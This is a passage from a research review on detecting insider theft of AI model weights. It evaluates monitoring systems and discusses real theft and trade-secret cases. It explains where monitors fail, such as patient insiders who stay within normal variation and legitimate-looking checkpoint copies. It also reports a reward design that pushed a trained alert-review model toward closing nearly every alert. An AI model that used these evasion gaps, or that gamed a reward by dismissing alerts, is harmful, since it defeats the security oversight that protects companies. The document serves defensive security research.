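His complete system adds tuned graph fusion and sends rare, severe signals directly to analysts. In three two-day simulations, it detected 127 of 209 attacks, or 61%. The policy guaranteed that 102 of these would reach analysts, so only 25 depended on Gemini 4's answer, and the model filtered out none of them. The model also reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, generated after Canale had finalized the design, the system detected 57% of attacks with the same number of false alerts, and the model filtered out four attacks.

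The 61% combines a high detection rate for the attack types used for tuning with a low one for later types. The system found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) in the first group and 14 of 81 (17%) in the second. The policy can stop the language model from dismissing an attack only if fusion has already detected it.

At this rate, the 200-person company would get a manageable number of false alerts, about 2,100 a year compared with more than 100,000 from baselines alone. But if the 17% figure is a fair guide, the company would probably miss an employee who stole a model in a new way.

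Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to review alerts. He first trained it on labelled alerts that didn't include the ten later types of attack. It then wrongly closed 11% of alerts on familiar attacks and 36% on the later types. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, raised both error rates in all six runs, with the rate on the later types reaching 43% to 86%.

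The reward may explain why. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was false and lost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it to a person earned nothing if it was false and half a point if it was an attack. If the probability of an attack is p, closing earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4. Canale couldn't confirm this explanation, and a penalty five times larger gave mixed results. Still, in a real company with one theft in thousands of alerts, p would almost always be far below 0.4, and a model that maximised this reward would close nearly every alert.

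### Ten models, one simulated company

*OrgForge-IT* compared ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. The main scores covered two insiders, one disgruntled and one malicious. All ten models identified both, so recall couldn't be used to rank them.

The models differed in how often they raised false alarms. On records from before anyone had done anything wrong, seven models each flagged about 2% of innocent employees, or one of the 48 people tested. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (one of these seven) had perfect final verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 6.3%. Llama 3.3 had the 81.3% rate mentioned earlier, which makes it useless as a filter. Even a 2% rate would flag about 20 innocent people among 1,000 researchers, and with only 48 people in the test, the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

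 Qwen3-Coder, at 2.3%, was close to the best group.

The eight models without perfect verdicts all flagged the same innocent man, attributing to him what the malicious insider had done after taking over his account. Opus and Devstral classified him as innocent. Opus's output cited a suspicious login from an unfamiliar device, using a different login method, while his normal work continued elsewhere. This kind of reasoning would help when an outsider steals a researcher's password, but not when the researcher steals weights using her own account and machine.

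Some of the test was also easier than real work. The malicious insider gathered files over three days, and all ten models pieced the sequence together, but the last record had a field giving the day the gathering began, which a real log wouldn't have. The first stage passed someone on only after two suspicious signals within seven days. That rule excluded a third employee, whose only mistake was to publish a password-like secret, so *OrgForge-IT* needed a separate check for cases like this. The rule would also exclude a theft of weights that produced only one unusual event, a single copy.

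### Alerts before the data leaves

An alert is most valuable while the copied file is still inside the company. Few studies measure whether alerts come that early, but *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection*, from September 2026, does, using CERT r6.2, a later version of the synthetic dataset. Each test had 4,000 users, five of them malicious. The system updated its estimate of each user's intentions daily and combined recommendations from 25 automated or human reviewers, some of whom the researchers assumed were compromised.

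With three compromised reviewers, the system flagged 28.3% of malicious users before any data left, along with 1.54% of innocent users. In a group of 4,000, it would flag about 62 innocent users for every 1.4 malicious users it caught in time. With nine, it caught 17.5% of malicious users in time and flagged 1.58% of innocent users. Two comparison systems gave almost no early warning. One missed nearly every malicious user, and the other typically raised its alerts within about two hours of the data leaving.

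These results required the system to act at 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 90% delayed the average intervention from about half a day after the first data left to nearly three days.

The study also proves a limit on the expected delay. It measures belief in log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that a user is malicious. If a malicious user's activity raises L by at least λ a day on average, and no single day changes it by more than m, then

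expected days until intervention ≤ (L at the threshold − L at the start + m) / λ

If the system starts from the true share of malicious users, 5 in 4,000, L is −6.7. L is 1.1 at a probability of 75%, so the evidence has to raise it by 7.8. If m is 2, the expected delay is at most about 10 days when λ is 1 and 98 days when λ is 0.1.

The guarantee therefore depends on thieves behaving differently from honest users before they take anything. The simulated insiders did, partly because the model made them impulsive. Without that impulsiveness, detection came 1.7 to 4.5 days later. According to the study, a patient insider could stay within normal variation and reduce λ towards zero, although documented insiders don't seem to behave this way.

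The researcher in Session B wouldn't need to be patient. An honest debugger would do everything the researcher does up to 22:31, so λ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the delay. The researcher also makes the copy in less than an hour, while the system updates its estimate once a day.

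## What monitoring in working organisations has found

Several organisations have run detectors on the records of their own staff. This is a harder test than a simulation because real employees do odd things for good reasons that nobody thought to simulate. To measure recall, researchers usually stage thefts and hide them among the real records.

### Does the access fit the job?

*elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system for catching employees who violate need-to-know, the principle that people should use only the information their work requires. An employee can violate this principle without breaking any access rule, so the system has to assess whether a permitted action makes sense for that person.

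Sensors on a large company's internal network captured 16 TB of traffic over 284 days. Software turned the traffic into 91 million events, in which about 3,900 people listed, read, wrote, moved, deleted, printed, emailed or searched for something. The sensors did not capture activity that stayed on people's own machines or, for privacy reasons, traffic to and from the internet.

Only 15% of the events came with a confirmed user. The researchers assigned users to 65% of the rest by looking at who had used the same computer shortly before and after. On a sample of 100, they agreed with two network engineers 99 times. The one disagreement concerned a machine with several users, which is common on research clusters.

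The staff directory supplied each person's job description, department, floor and projects. ELICIT also built a social network for each person from their department, emails and project colleagues. One of its 76 detectors counted the documents a person took from the folders of people outside her network, and raised an alert if their share was higher than experts considered reasonable. Another detected printing on a different floor from the person's office, which happened with only 5% of documents. Others compared the number of files someone opened in 15 minutes with her own history.

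To combine the alerts, ELICIT used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more likely. Three experts with experience of real insider cases estimated how often malicious and innocent employees would do each suspicious thing. If p and q are those two estimates, and the detector for that activity has a false-alarm rate of a, an alert multiplies the odds that the person is malicious by

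(p + (1 − p)a) / (q + (1 − q)a)

Suppose the experts expect an activity from half of malicious employees and 2% of innocent ones. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, an alert multiplies the odds that an employee is malicious by about 15. With no false alarms, it would multiply them by 25. ELICIT multiplies together the factors for all the detectors that fired, which assumes that the activities occur independently among malicious employees and among innocent ones. It converts the result into a threat score from 0 to 1 and flags anyone who scores above 0.5.

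### Six staged thefts

A red team wrote 15 theft scenarios inspired by public spy cases and carried out five on the live network, three of them twice. In one, a system administrator collected financial reports, and in another, a disgruntled employee gathered sensitive documents before leaving. The thieves used their own accounts and knew what to steal, but chose how to do it. A go-between then removed their activity from the records, restored one theft at a time, and told ELICIT's developers only which month to search.

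The researchers discarded two of the eight runs because a wrong setting had let the thief's traffic bypass the sensors. The other six covered 19 days of theft. ELICIT flagged the thief on 16 of those days, a recall of 0.84. It also flagged an average of 23 innocent people a day out of 1,548 active users, a false-positive rate of 0.015.

The monitoring caught five of six thefts, or five of eight if the discarded runs count as misses. The lower figure is relevant because a real thief's traffic could also bypass the sensors.

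ELICIT completely missed the theft that most resembles a theft of model weights. An employee took proprietary software from an internal repository over two days, and ELICIT ranked him 149th and 238th among the staff. The sensors had recorded the downloads, but most detectors were designed for documents, and nobody had written a detector for the repository's server. A company that bought a document-monitoring system and assumed it covered checkpoint storage could have the same gap.

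### What 23 flags a day add up to

At 23 flags a day, ELICIT would produce 5,750 flags in a year of 250 working days. If one employee a year stole something over three days, about the average length of the staged thefts, ELICIT would flag that person 2.5 times on average. Because thefts would be so rare, only about one flag in 2,300 would concern one.

ELICIT ranked users better than these figures suggest. On 15 of the 16 days when it flagged the thief, that person's score was the highest or second highest in the company. A team that opened only the two highest-scoring cases each day would have caught the thief on 15 of 19 days, with at most 500 reviews a year. That limit is chosen with hindsight and based on six thefts, but it suggests that the 0.5 threshold led to unnecessary reviews.

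According to Maloof and Stephens, analysts could also clear innocent people quickly because the system showed each person's history and context. Administrative staff made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of false alarms, so they set off false alarms nearly six times as often as everyone else. They worked across departments and used a lot of files. At an AI company, engineers who convert checkpoints or run evaluations for every team would probably also set off many false alarms.

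### Google's version

Google has used a more recent need-to-know test since 2018, which Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Facade*. It replaces the experts' estimates with two kinds of neural network. One turns facts about a person, such as role, team, projects and meetings, into a list of numbers c. The other turns a document, database table or internal website into a list a, based on who has opened it before. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between them:

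score = 1 − (c · a) / (|c| |a|)

Training gives low scores to real accesses and high scores to artificial combinations of people and resources, so it needs no examples of theft. However, it relies on the assumption that nearly all recorded activity is honest.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade on staged attacks mixed into Google's real records and report a false-positive rate below 0.01% per person per day. Google has more than 100,000 employees, so this is roughly the ten reviews a day they set as their limit. They acknowledge that such a strict limit lowers recall. At the same rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would have about 25 false flags a year, compared with about 3,700 at ELICIT's rate.

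Facade's false-positive rate for single accesses was as low as 0.0003%. Google's staff make tens of billions of accesses a year, so even that rate would produce at least 30,000 false alerts a year, which is one reason Facade also scores each person's activity as a whole. Facade has detected staged incidents, and in its first weeks it also uncovered several real, serious malicious events that nobody had suspected.

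### PRODIGAL

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a larger staged test at an unnamed organisation with about 5,500 monitored users. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the resulting system, PRODIGAL. Software on each workstation recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including file access, email, printing and web browsing. Each month, a separate red team added malicious activity to the records of real people whose normal work suited the scenario. PRODIGAL's developers did not learn which activity had been added until they had submitted their results.

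In September 2012, the red team altered the records of 13 people on a total of 98 days, mostly to represent small groups stealing intellectual property to start a rival company. The developers ran 484 experiments on data from September and October. Their best method for scoring single days learned to tell real days from scrambled ones, in which each measure had a plausible value but the combination made no sense. It treated a real day as suspicious if it resembled a scrambled one. A second detector looked for a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal. The table compares the two methods' results for September.

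| Detector | Area under the curve | Malicious days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Ringleader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

Reviewing 500 days of activity a month means about 25 per working day, close to ELICIT's 23. At that workload, analysts would have found 43 of the 98 malicious days using the detector with the worse area under the curve, and 3 using the one with the better area. The ringleader detector did well because somebody had guessed roughly the right scenario in advance, but in October it put only 12 of 44 malicious days in the top 500.

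PRODIGAL computed more than 100 measures of each person's activity. Comparing each day with the same person's other days was the most useful way to scale them. A detector that relied on the share of a person's file activity involving removable drives worked well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.88. A detector of unusual web activity did no better than guessing.

These rankings partly reflect what the red team chose to do. Its members, playing thieves, copied files to removable drives and hardly used the web. A company that blocks such drives would learn little from measuring their use, but the share of a researcher's checkpoint copies that go outside her project's storage might serve a similar purpose.

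Weak measures mattered in combination. When the researchers removed 29 measures that varied little from day to day, the best method's area fell from 0.970 to 0.793. An analyst who picked a few obvious warning signs by hand would have discarded much of the evidence.

In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), Goldberg, Young and colleagues extended the test to 16 months and 54 staged incidents. The best detector changed from month to month, so they combined detectors automatically, and the combination usually performed within about five percent of the best one. Its monthly area under the curve ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. In two October 2012 incidents, the best detector ranked the first malicious day 17th and 13th out of about 150,000. Finding one such day could lead an analyst to the rest of the group.

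Goldberg and colleagues also say they couldn't measure PRODIGAL's true precision or recall, because the test had to count everyone the red team hadn't touched as innocent. The system was also slow. The research version took up to three weeks to process a month of records, and a version for real use scored people weekly, while the researcher in session B finishes her copy in under an hour.

### The FBI gives up on prediction

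After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an agent who passed secrets to Russia, the FBI, which had records of real spies to study, tried to predict which employees would betray it. Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013) reports that the system did statistically worse than random.

Reidy later said the early system relied too much on the Hanssen case, according to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013). His colleague Kate Randal blamed bad science and complained that much research on insiders looked only at the guilty. Such research can't show whether a trait is more common among spies than among everyone else.

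*Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, Reidy's 2013 slides, describes how the bureau compared 65 espionage cases and more than 200 other problem employees with the rest of the workforce, who served as controls. The average amounts of data leaving by five routes did not differ significantly between the groups. Fewer than 2% of people moved more than 80% of the data, so an average mostly reflects a few heavy users.

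Comparing people with their own past activity worked slightly better. Within 90 days, 21% of the test group had unusual data volumes more than once, compared with 12% of the controls, a likelihood ratio of only 1.75. If one employee in 1,000 is a thief, a flagged employee has about a one in 570 chance of being one. Among 1,000 researchers, this measure would flag about 120 honest people every three months and miss most of the thieves. Most of the test group were not spies, so the ratio for spies alone could be higher or lower.

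Reidy told companies to start with deterrence, for instance by reminding staff at the right moment that their handling of data is visible. For detection, he recommended comparing each person's activity with at least six months of their own history, and relying mainly on logs of data entering and leaving and on personnel records. He considered the personnel records much more valuable than monitoring software. A security team would waste its time investigating everyone who printed more than usual on a Friday afternoon, but it might find something if it looked only at those who had been fired that morning.

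A resignation could play the same role for a checkpoint copy. The researcher in session B has accepted a job with a competitor, which would distinguish her from the researcher in session A if the company knew. But she may not tell anyone until after she has made the copy, and most researchers who resign steal nothing. Reidy called the newer approach far more effective than prediction, but neither his slides nor the two press reports give a recall or false-positive rate for the whole programme.

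### A billion logins at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos login records are public, so other researchers can test detectors on them. They cover 1.05 billion events over 58 days and give the user, the computers at both ends, the type of login and whether it succeeded. Canale trained his detectors on seven days of records and scored them on the 169 red-team cases that followed.

| Detector | Red-team cases found | False alerts a day |
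|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 37% | 32,000 |
| Isolation Forest | 34% | 3,700 |
| Sequence model | 18% | 30,000 |
| Fusion, strong discount | 0% | 3 |
| The same fusion with a neural network | 11% | 7.5 |

The first four found no cases when limited to ten false alerts a day, or even to 100. The 11% in the last row comes entirely from the one alert mentioned earlier.

The detectors failed because a red-team login to an unfamiliar machine looks like the millions of legitimate logins by people using a machine for the first time. The strong discount reduces such common signals so much that roughly 3,900 would have to arrive at once to raise one person's risk to the alert level. Even then, fusion would require a second kind of signal.

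An honest first login and a malicious one look the same in a login log, so a useful second signal has to come from a system that records a different part of the activity. Storage logs could show whether the person went on to read a checkpoint, job logs whether a scheduled run explained the read, and network logs where the data went. An AI developer that kept detailed records of checkpoint access and nothing else would have much the same problem as Canale had with the logins.

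### Simulated and real results

In Canale's simulated company, tuned graph fusion found 71% of attacks with at most ten false alerts a day. At Los Alamos, it found 0% or 11%. The drop has several possible causes, and the test can't separate them. The simulated company had 35 linked log sources, while Los Alamos supplied one. The simulation also had tables showing who owned which device, ten times as many attacks a day, and staff who behaved far more uniformly than real people do.

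Kantchelian and colleagues similarly criticise the CERT data because its honest behaviour is randomly generated, so a detector may raise fewer false alarms on it than it would at a large company.

Real records don't always give worse results. ELICIT flagged thieves on 84% of their active days, with about 15 false flags a day per 1,000 people. Canale's limit of ten false alerts a day among 200 people equals 50 per 1,000. By this rough comparison, ELICIT, a system from 2007, did better in a real company than the best fusion method did in a simulated one. It had useful context about jobs and projects, and most of the staged thieves looked for material unrelated to their work, which it was designed to detect.

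The share of alerts that are real also depends on the type of incident. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents at a company. Of the alerts it sent to human reviewers, 34% were real problems, compared with about one flag in 2,300 in the ELICIT example. Another 17% were harmless activity correctly recognised as attack-like, mostly from the company's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms.

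The most common real problem was an exposed password or key, which happens much more often than a theft of weights. Most of the false alerts came from agents analysing large codebases. An agent searching through training code and checkpoints for the cause of a loss spike would produce a similar session.

### When the researcher is allowed to open the checkpoint

ELICIT and Facade are both designed to detect people who use information that doesn't fit their work. Kantchelian and colleagues state the assumption behind this approach, which is that a rogue employee will behave unusually for someone with the same role and access. In session B, the researcher reads checkpoints from her own training run, as her colleagues do, during a real loss spike. ELICIT's social-network detector would count no files from outside her network, and Facade would probably give her a low score because people like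 her routinely open those files.

Facade also discards an alert if enough people with similar colleagues opened similar resources at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason. This would remove many false alarms after a loss spike, but it could also remove the alert on session B if several of that researcher's teammates were investigating the same spike.

A narrower test would check whether the person's current project needs this checkpoint, in this form and in this place. The company would need to record who is working on each project, which checkpoints the project uses and where it normally stores copies. This test could flag a researcher who reads the weights of a model she has never worked on, or who moved to another team months ago but kept her access. It could flag someone who copies the optimiser state when their evaluation work needs only the weights. It could flag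 an AI agent that loads one project's checkpoint while working on another project, even if the researcher who started it has permission to open both projects' checkpoints.

An outsider using a stolen account might also fail the test, because he may not know which files belong to the account owner's project. An insider who takes her own project's weights and then collects training code and data recipes from other teams might fail it too.

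Session B would still pass at 22:31, because the researcher is on the right project, a weights-only copy is ordinary, and she saves it to her team's scratch storage. The test could not flag her until she moved the file somewhere the project doesn't use, and then only if the company recorded that move.

No published study appears to have tried this test on model checkpoints. The test's false-positive rate would depend heavily on how the company defined a project. If one project covered everything related to a new model, nearly every researcher would pass. If each training run were a separate project, the test would flag people who compare runs, fix a colleague's failed job or have just joined the team, and also the engineers who convert checkpoints for everyone.

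## Signals investigators relied on in theft cases and disputed cases

Session B ends with a copy on team storage. In cases that reach investigators, the file has usually gone beyond team storage, and often nobody denies the copying. The open questions are why the person made the copy, whether they used it and whether it legally counts as theft. Session records have helped answer these questions, but rarely without other evidence.

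### Fifty thefts from one database

CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a database of crimes by employees, contractors and business partners. It held more than 550 cases when Hanley, Dean and colleagues used it for *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (2011). They selected 50 thefts of intellectual property, out of 64, that had probably left evidence monitoring software could detect.

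| Feature | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Thief was an engineer or scientist | 44% | 22 |
| Thief was a manager | 18% | 9 |
| Thief was a salesperson | 14% | 7 |
| Thief was a programmer | 10% | 5 |
| Work email | 30% | 15 |
| Removable media | 30% | 15 |
| Remote access from outside | 28% | 14 |
| Laptop | 20% | 10 |
| Other network transfer | 6% | 3 |
| Clear evidence of concealment | 12% | 6 |

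Some thieves used more than one channel, including about half of those who used email. Most worked on the company's premises. Only 10 are known to have acted outside normal hours, which fits MITRE's advice to ignore working hours unless they are extreme.

These figures all describe thieves, and calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the same figures for honest staff. If 44% of the staff at these companies were engineers or scientists, the first row would contain no information about who steals. In a research group where nearly everybody is an engineer, job title can't help identify a thief.

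The channels thieves used also depended on the period and the files involved. Those who used removable media mostly chose CDs before 2005 and portable drives afterwards. Thieves took business plans almost entirely over the network. They used other routes more often for source code and finished software, and Hanley and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of file size. Full model weights would probably resemble the software, since a 140 GB file is too large to email, while an 84 MB adapter would be closer to an office document.

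### The month before leaving

*Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, a review by the psychologists Shaw and Stock, reports that 56% of thieves acted within 30 days of leaving and that about 65% had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. Both figures come from an earlier paper by Moore and colleagues at CERT, who, according to the review, examined 50 cases that had gone through the courts. With 50 cases, sampling error alone means the true share acting within 30 days of leaving could be anywhere from 42% to 69%.

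Timing is one of the few signals whose frequency among honest researchers a company can estimate. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example leave each year. At any moment, about 8 of the 1,000, or 0.83%, are in their last month. If 56% of theft sessions happen in the researcher's last month, the likelihood ratio is 56 divided by 0.83, or about 67.

Used alone, that ratio still leaves roughly 7,400 honest sessions for every theft session. The company could spend a day reviewing the last month of activity for each of the 100 people who leave, instead of reviewing sessions one at a time. With one theft a year, about one leaver in 180 would be a thief, and the reviews would take less than half as long as spending five minutes on each of the 25,000 alerts in the earlier example.

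The accepted job can't simply be multiplied in as a second signal, because people who are about to leave usually have one.

Honest employees also copy files when they leave, to hand over projects, archive results and clear their storage. Shaw and Stock cite a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 59% of people who had left a job or been asked to leave said they had taken company data. It is therefore ordinary to find some work files in a former employee's personal account. Finding a complete set of weights there should be much rarer, although nobody has published the figure.

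### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. The documents concerned the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres, and the public accounts don't mention model weights.

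Spread evenly over a year, 2,000 pages is about eight per working day. That would barely have stood out against a baseline of normal upload volume, and Google missed the uploads at the time.

According to the March 2024 indictment, Google detected a later upload in December 2023 and asked Ding about it. He said he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google then searched his older network activity and found the year of uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

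The December alert was correct, but Google found Ding's explanation plausible until it learned about the conference. The researcher in session B would have a better explanation than Ding's because her loss spike is real.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret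 theft*.

### Apple's car project

US prosecutors have charged three engineers with stealing secrets from Apple's former self-driving car project. In each case, someone had a reason to investigate the engineer before anyone checked the logs.

Xiaolang Zhang returned to Apple from paternity leave in April 2018 and told his supervisor that he was resigning, moving to China and joining a Chinese electric-car company. According to the FBI's complaint, the supervisor thought he was being evasive and called the security team. The team found that his network activity had risen sharply in the days before the meeting, with bulk searches and large downloads from confidential databases. Cameras had recorded him leaving the campus one evening with a large box. He admitted taking hardware and moving files to his wife's laptop, and he pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in August 2022.

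About 2,700 Apple employees, including Zhang, had access to the project's databases, so checking his permissions would not have flagged him. The increase in his activity compared with his own past level was more informative, as were his physical movements, which session records don't contain.

The other two cases rest on allegations. Prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen in January 2019 after a colleague saw him taking photographs in a restricted workspace. They say he had more than 2,000 confidential files on a personal computer and had applied for a job at a competitor. Weibao Wang left Apple in April 2018, more than four months after accepting a job with another company working on self-driving cars. According to the indictment, access logs reviewed after he left showed that he had used sensitive material heavily in his last days at the company. He flew to China on the night the FBI searched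 his home.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

The closest case to session B is xAI's claim against Li, a researcher. He helped train the company's Grok models and had access to its whole technology stack. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI.

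On 11 August, a routine review of logs from software meant to prevent exfiltration revealed the transfer. The software had recorded the transfer as intended, but the review came 17 days after the copying and 10 days after Li's last day, when he signed a certificate saying he had returned everything.

xAI alleges that Li tried to cover his tracks by deleting records and disguising files, and that he admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. It also alleges that he changed the password to the most important account after receiving its demand letter and failed to disclose other accounts. The complaint lists model weights among the company's trade secrets, but describes what Li took only as "cutting-edge AI technologies". Press reports refer to the source code.

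In September 2025, a judge found enough evidence to issue a temporary order against Li. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred him from generative AI work at competitors until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds, and isn't a verdict. Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order but raised Li's right not to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). No final ruling on Li himself appears to be public.

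xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. The same judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had induced the thefts or used the secrets, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote, as Courthouse News reported. She dismissed an amended version in June without allowing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

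An employee's session record can show that a file left, but evidence of what a competitor did with it would be on the competitor's computers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, argues that without deep access to the competitor's systems, training data and development history, nobody may be able to tell whether stolen code contributed to a particular ability of a finished model. Stolen weights might be easier to recognise if the competitor ran them unchanged.

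### Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos

Lee, a Taiwanese-born American, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the mid-1990s, the FBI began to suspect him of giving China the design of a warhead. It found no proof of that, but while investigating, it discovered that in 1993, 1994 and 1997 he had moved large amounts of weapons code from the classified network to an unclassified one and onto portable tapes. Reportedly, the laboratory's anomaly detector had flagged some of these transfers at the time, but no one followed up.

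The evidence against Lee looked strong. He had moved an unusual volume of extremely sensitive files to a place where they didn't belong, seven tapes were missing, and he had deleted files after losing access to the secure area in early 1999. Prosecutors suggested that he had wanted the codes to help him find a job abroad. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups because he had lost work in an earlier change of computer systems, and that he had thrown the missing ones away.

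Investigators could establish from computer records which files Wen Ho Lee had copied and when, but not whether the copies were a backup or a collection meant for someone else, or what had happened to a tape after it left the machine. The government charged him with 59 offences and held him for 278 days, mostly in solitary confinement. An FBI agent later admitted giving incorrect testimony that Lee had deceived a colleague. In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

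Lee did break the rules, but it was an error to treat proof of improper copying as strong evidence of espionage.

### Sergey Aleynikov at Goldman Sachs

On his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code for the bank's high-frequency trading system to a server in Germany and deleted records of what he had done. He was about to join a start-up that planned to build a competing system. Goldman's monitoring of outgoing transfers detected the uploads, and the FBI arrested him within a month.

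Aleynikov said he had wanted the open-source code that was mixed in with the bank's own. A federal jury convicted him in December 2010. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2012, after he had spent about a year in prison. It ruled that the code was not physical property, as one law required, and that the trading system was not a product for sale, as the other required. Congress changed the second law later that year.

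New York State then prosecuted him for the same conduct. Although the transfer log never changed, a jury convicted him on one count in 2015, the trial judge threw out that verdict, and higher state courts restored it in 2017 and 2018.

Using convictions to label real cases is a problem when training a detector, because court rulings can change. By that standard, Aleynikov's session was theft in 2011, not theft in 2013, and theft again in 2018. One of CERT's anonymous cases, an investment-bank programmer who uploaded source code after resigning, closely resembles his. A better target for the detector is unauthorised transfer, which the records can establish. People who have other evidence can then judge intent and guilt.

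### OpenAI's device files

In October 2026, OpenAI told a court that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. OpenAI made the claim in a lawsuit Apple had filed against it in July over hardware secrets. OpenAI says he sent some of the files on his last day and later presented its product plans to senior Apple managers (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

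Apple denies the claims. Its lawyers wrote that they had found no OpenAI files on its servers, and that the phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the employee's work number. These statements don't directly contradict OpenAI's account of the transfers, because a person could send files to his own accounts without any of them reaching Apple's servers. Neither company's records cover the whole route from OpenAI to the employee to Apple.

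The court had made no findings on either side's statements when Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) described the filings. Dent (2026) reports in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* that the wider case was still contested on 1 December. A trial is likely in October 2027.

OpenAI says some of the transfers took place just after midnight on 2 June in Singapore. That was shortly after 9 a.m. on 1 June in San Francisco, so a monitor set to California time would have recorded them as ordinary morning uploads.

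### Six signals in both groups

The table covers the three most detailed theft cases and the three disputed ones. The entries for Li and OpenAI's claim are allegations.

| Signal | Ding | Zhang | Li | Lee | Aleynikov | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual volume | Small daily amounts | Sharp rise | Not stated | Very large | Large | More than 100 files |
| Personal or outside destination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Portable tapes | Yes | Yes |
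| Close to departure | Only the last steps | Yes | Three days before resigning | No | Last day | Last day |
| Undisclosed outside work | Yes | New job, disclosed on resigning | Job accepted before resigning | Possible job search | New job, after giving notice | Not stated |
| Access beyond the project | Not the main issue | Not the main issue | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Deletion or disguise | Yes | Not the main issue | Yes | Deleted files | Deleted records | Not stated |

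A personal or outside destination is the most consistent signal, appearing in all six columns. It is a good reason to open an investigation, because few projects need files in somebody's private account. But it can't separate the theft cases from the disputed ones, because Lee's tapes and Aleynikov's server were as unauthorised as Ding's cloud account.

Volume is a less reliable signal. Zhang, whose activity changed within days, stood out by volume, but Ding took less data per day than many people read. Lee's transfers were enormous for the time, but the government never proved that he gave the files to anyone.

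Thieves in these cases rarely went beyond their own projects for material. Shaw and Stock report that 75% took material they were authorised to access, often because they had helped to create it and felt entitled to it. Detectors that look for access beyond a person's need to know are therefore likely to miss many thefts. The finding also suggests that most real thieves differ from MITRE's volunteers, who had to search for their material.

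Timing near departure helps in choosing whom to review, as the earlier calculation shows, but it wouldn't have led anyone to Ding's uploads in 2022. It is also as clear in Aleynikov's case as in Li's.

The timing and target of a deletion matter more than the fact that it happened. Deletion can suggest that a person knew the copying was wrong, but people also delete files to free up space or because they have been told they shouldn't have them. Clearing old checkpoints from scratch storage is routine, while removing the records of one transfer just after making it needs an explanation, which may still be something other than theft. Only 6 of CERT's 50 cases contained clear evidence of concealment in any form.

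Undisclosed outside work best separates the theft cases from the disputed ones, though six hand-picked cases are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. Ding was running a company while employed at Google, whereas Aleynikov had given notice, and nobody proved the suggestion that Lee was copying code for a new employer. Evidence of outside work comes from personnel records, public announcements and other people, as Reidy's experience at the FBI would suggest.

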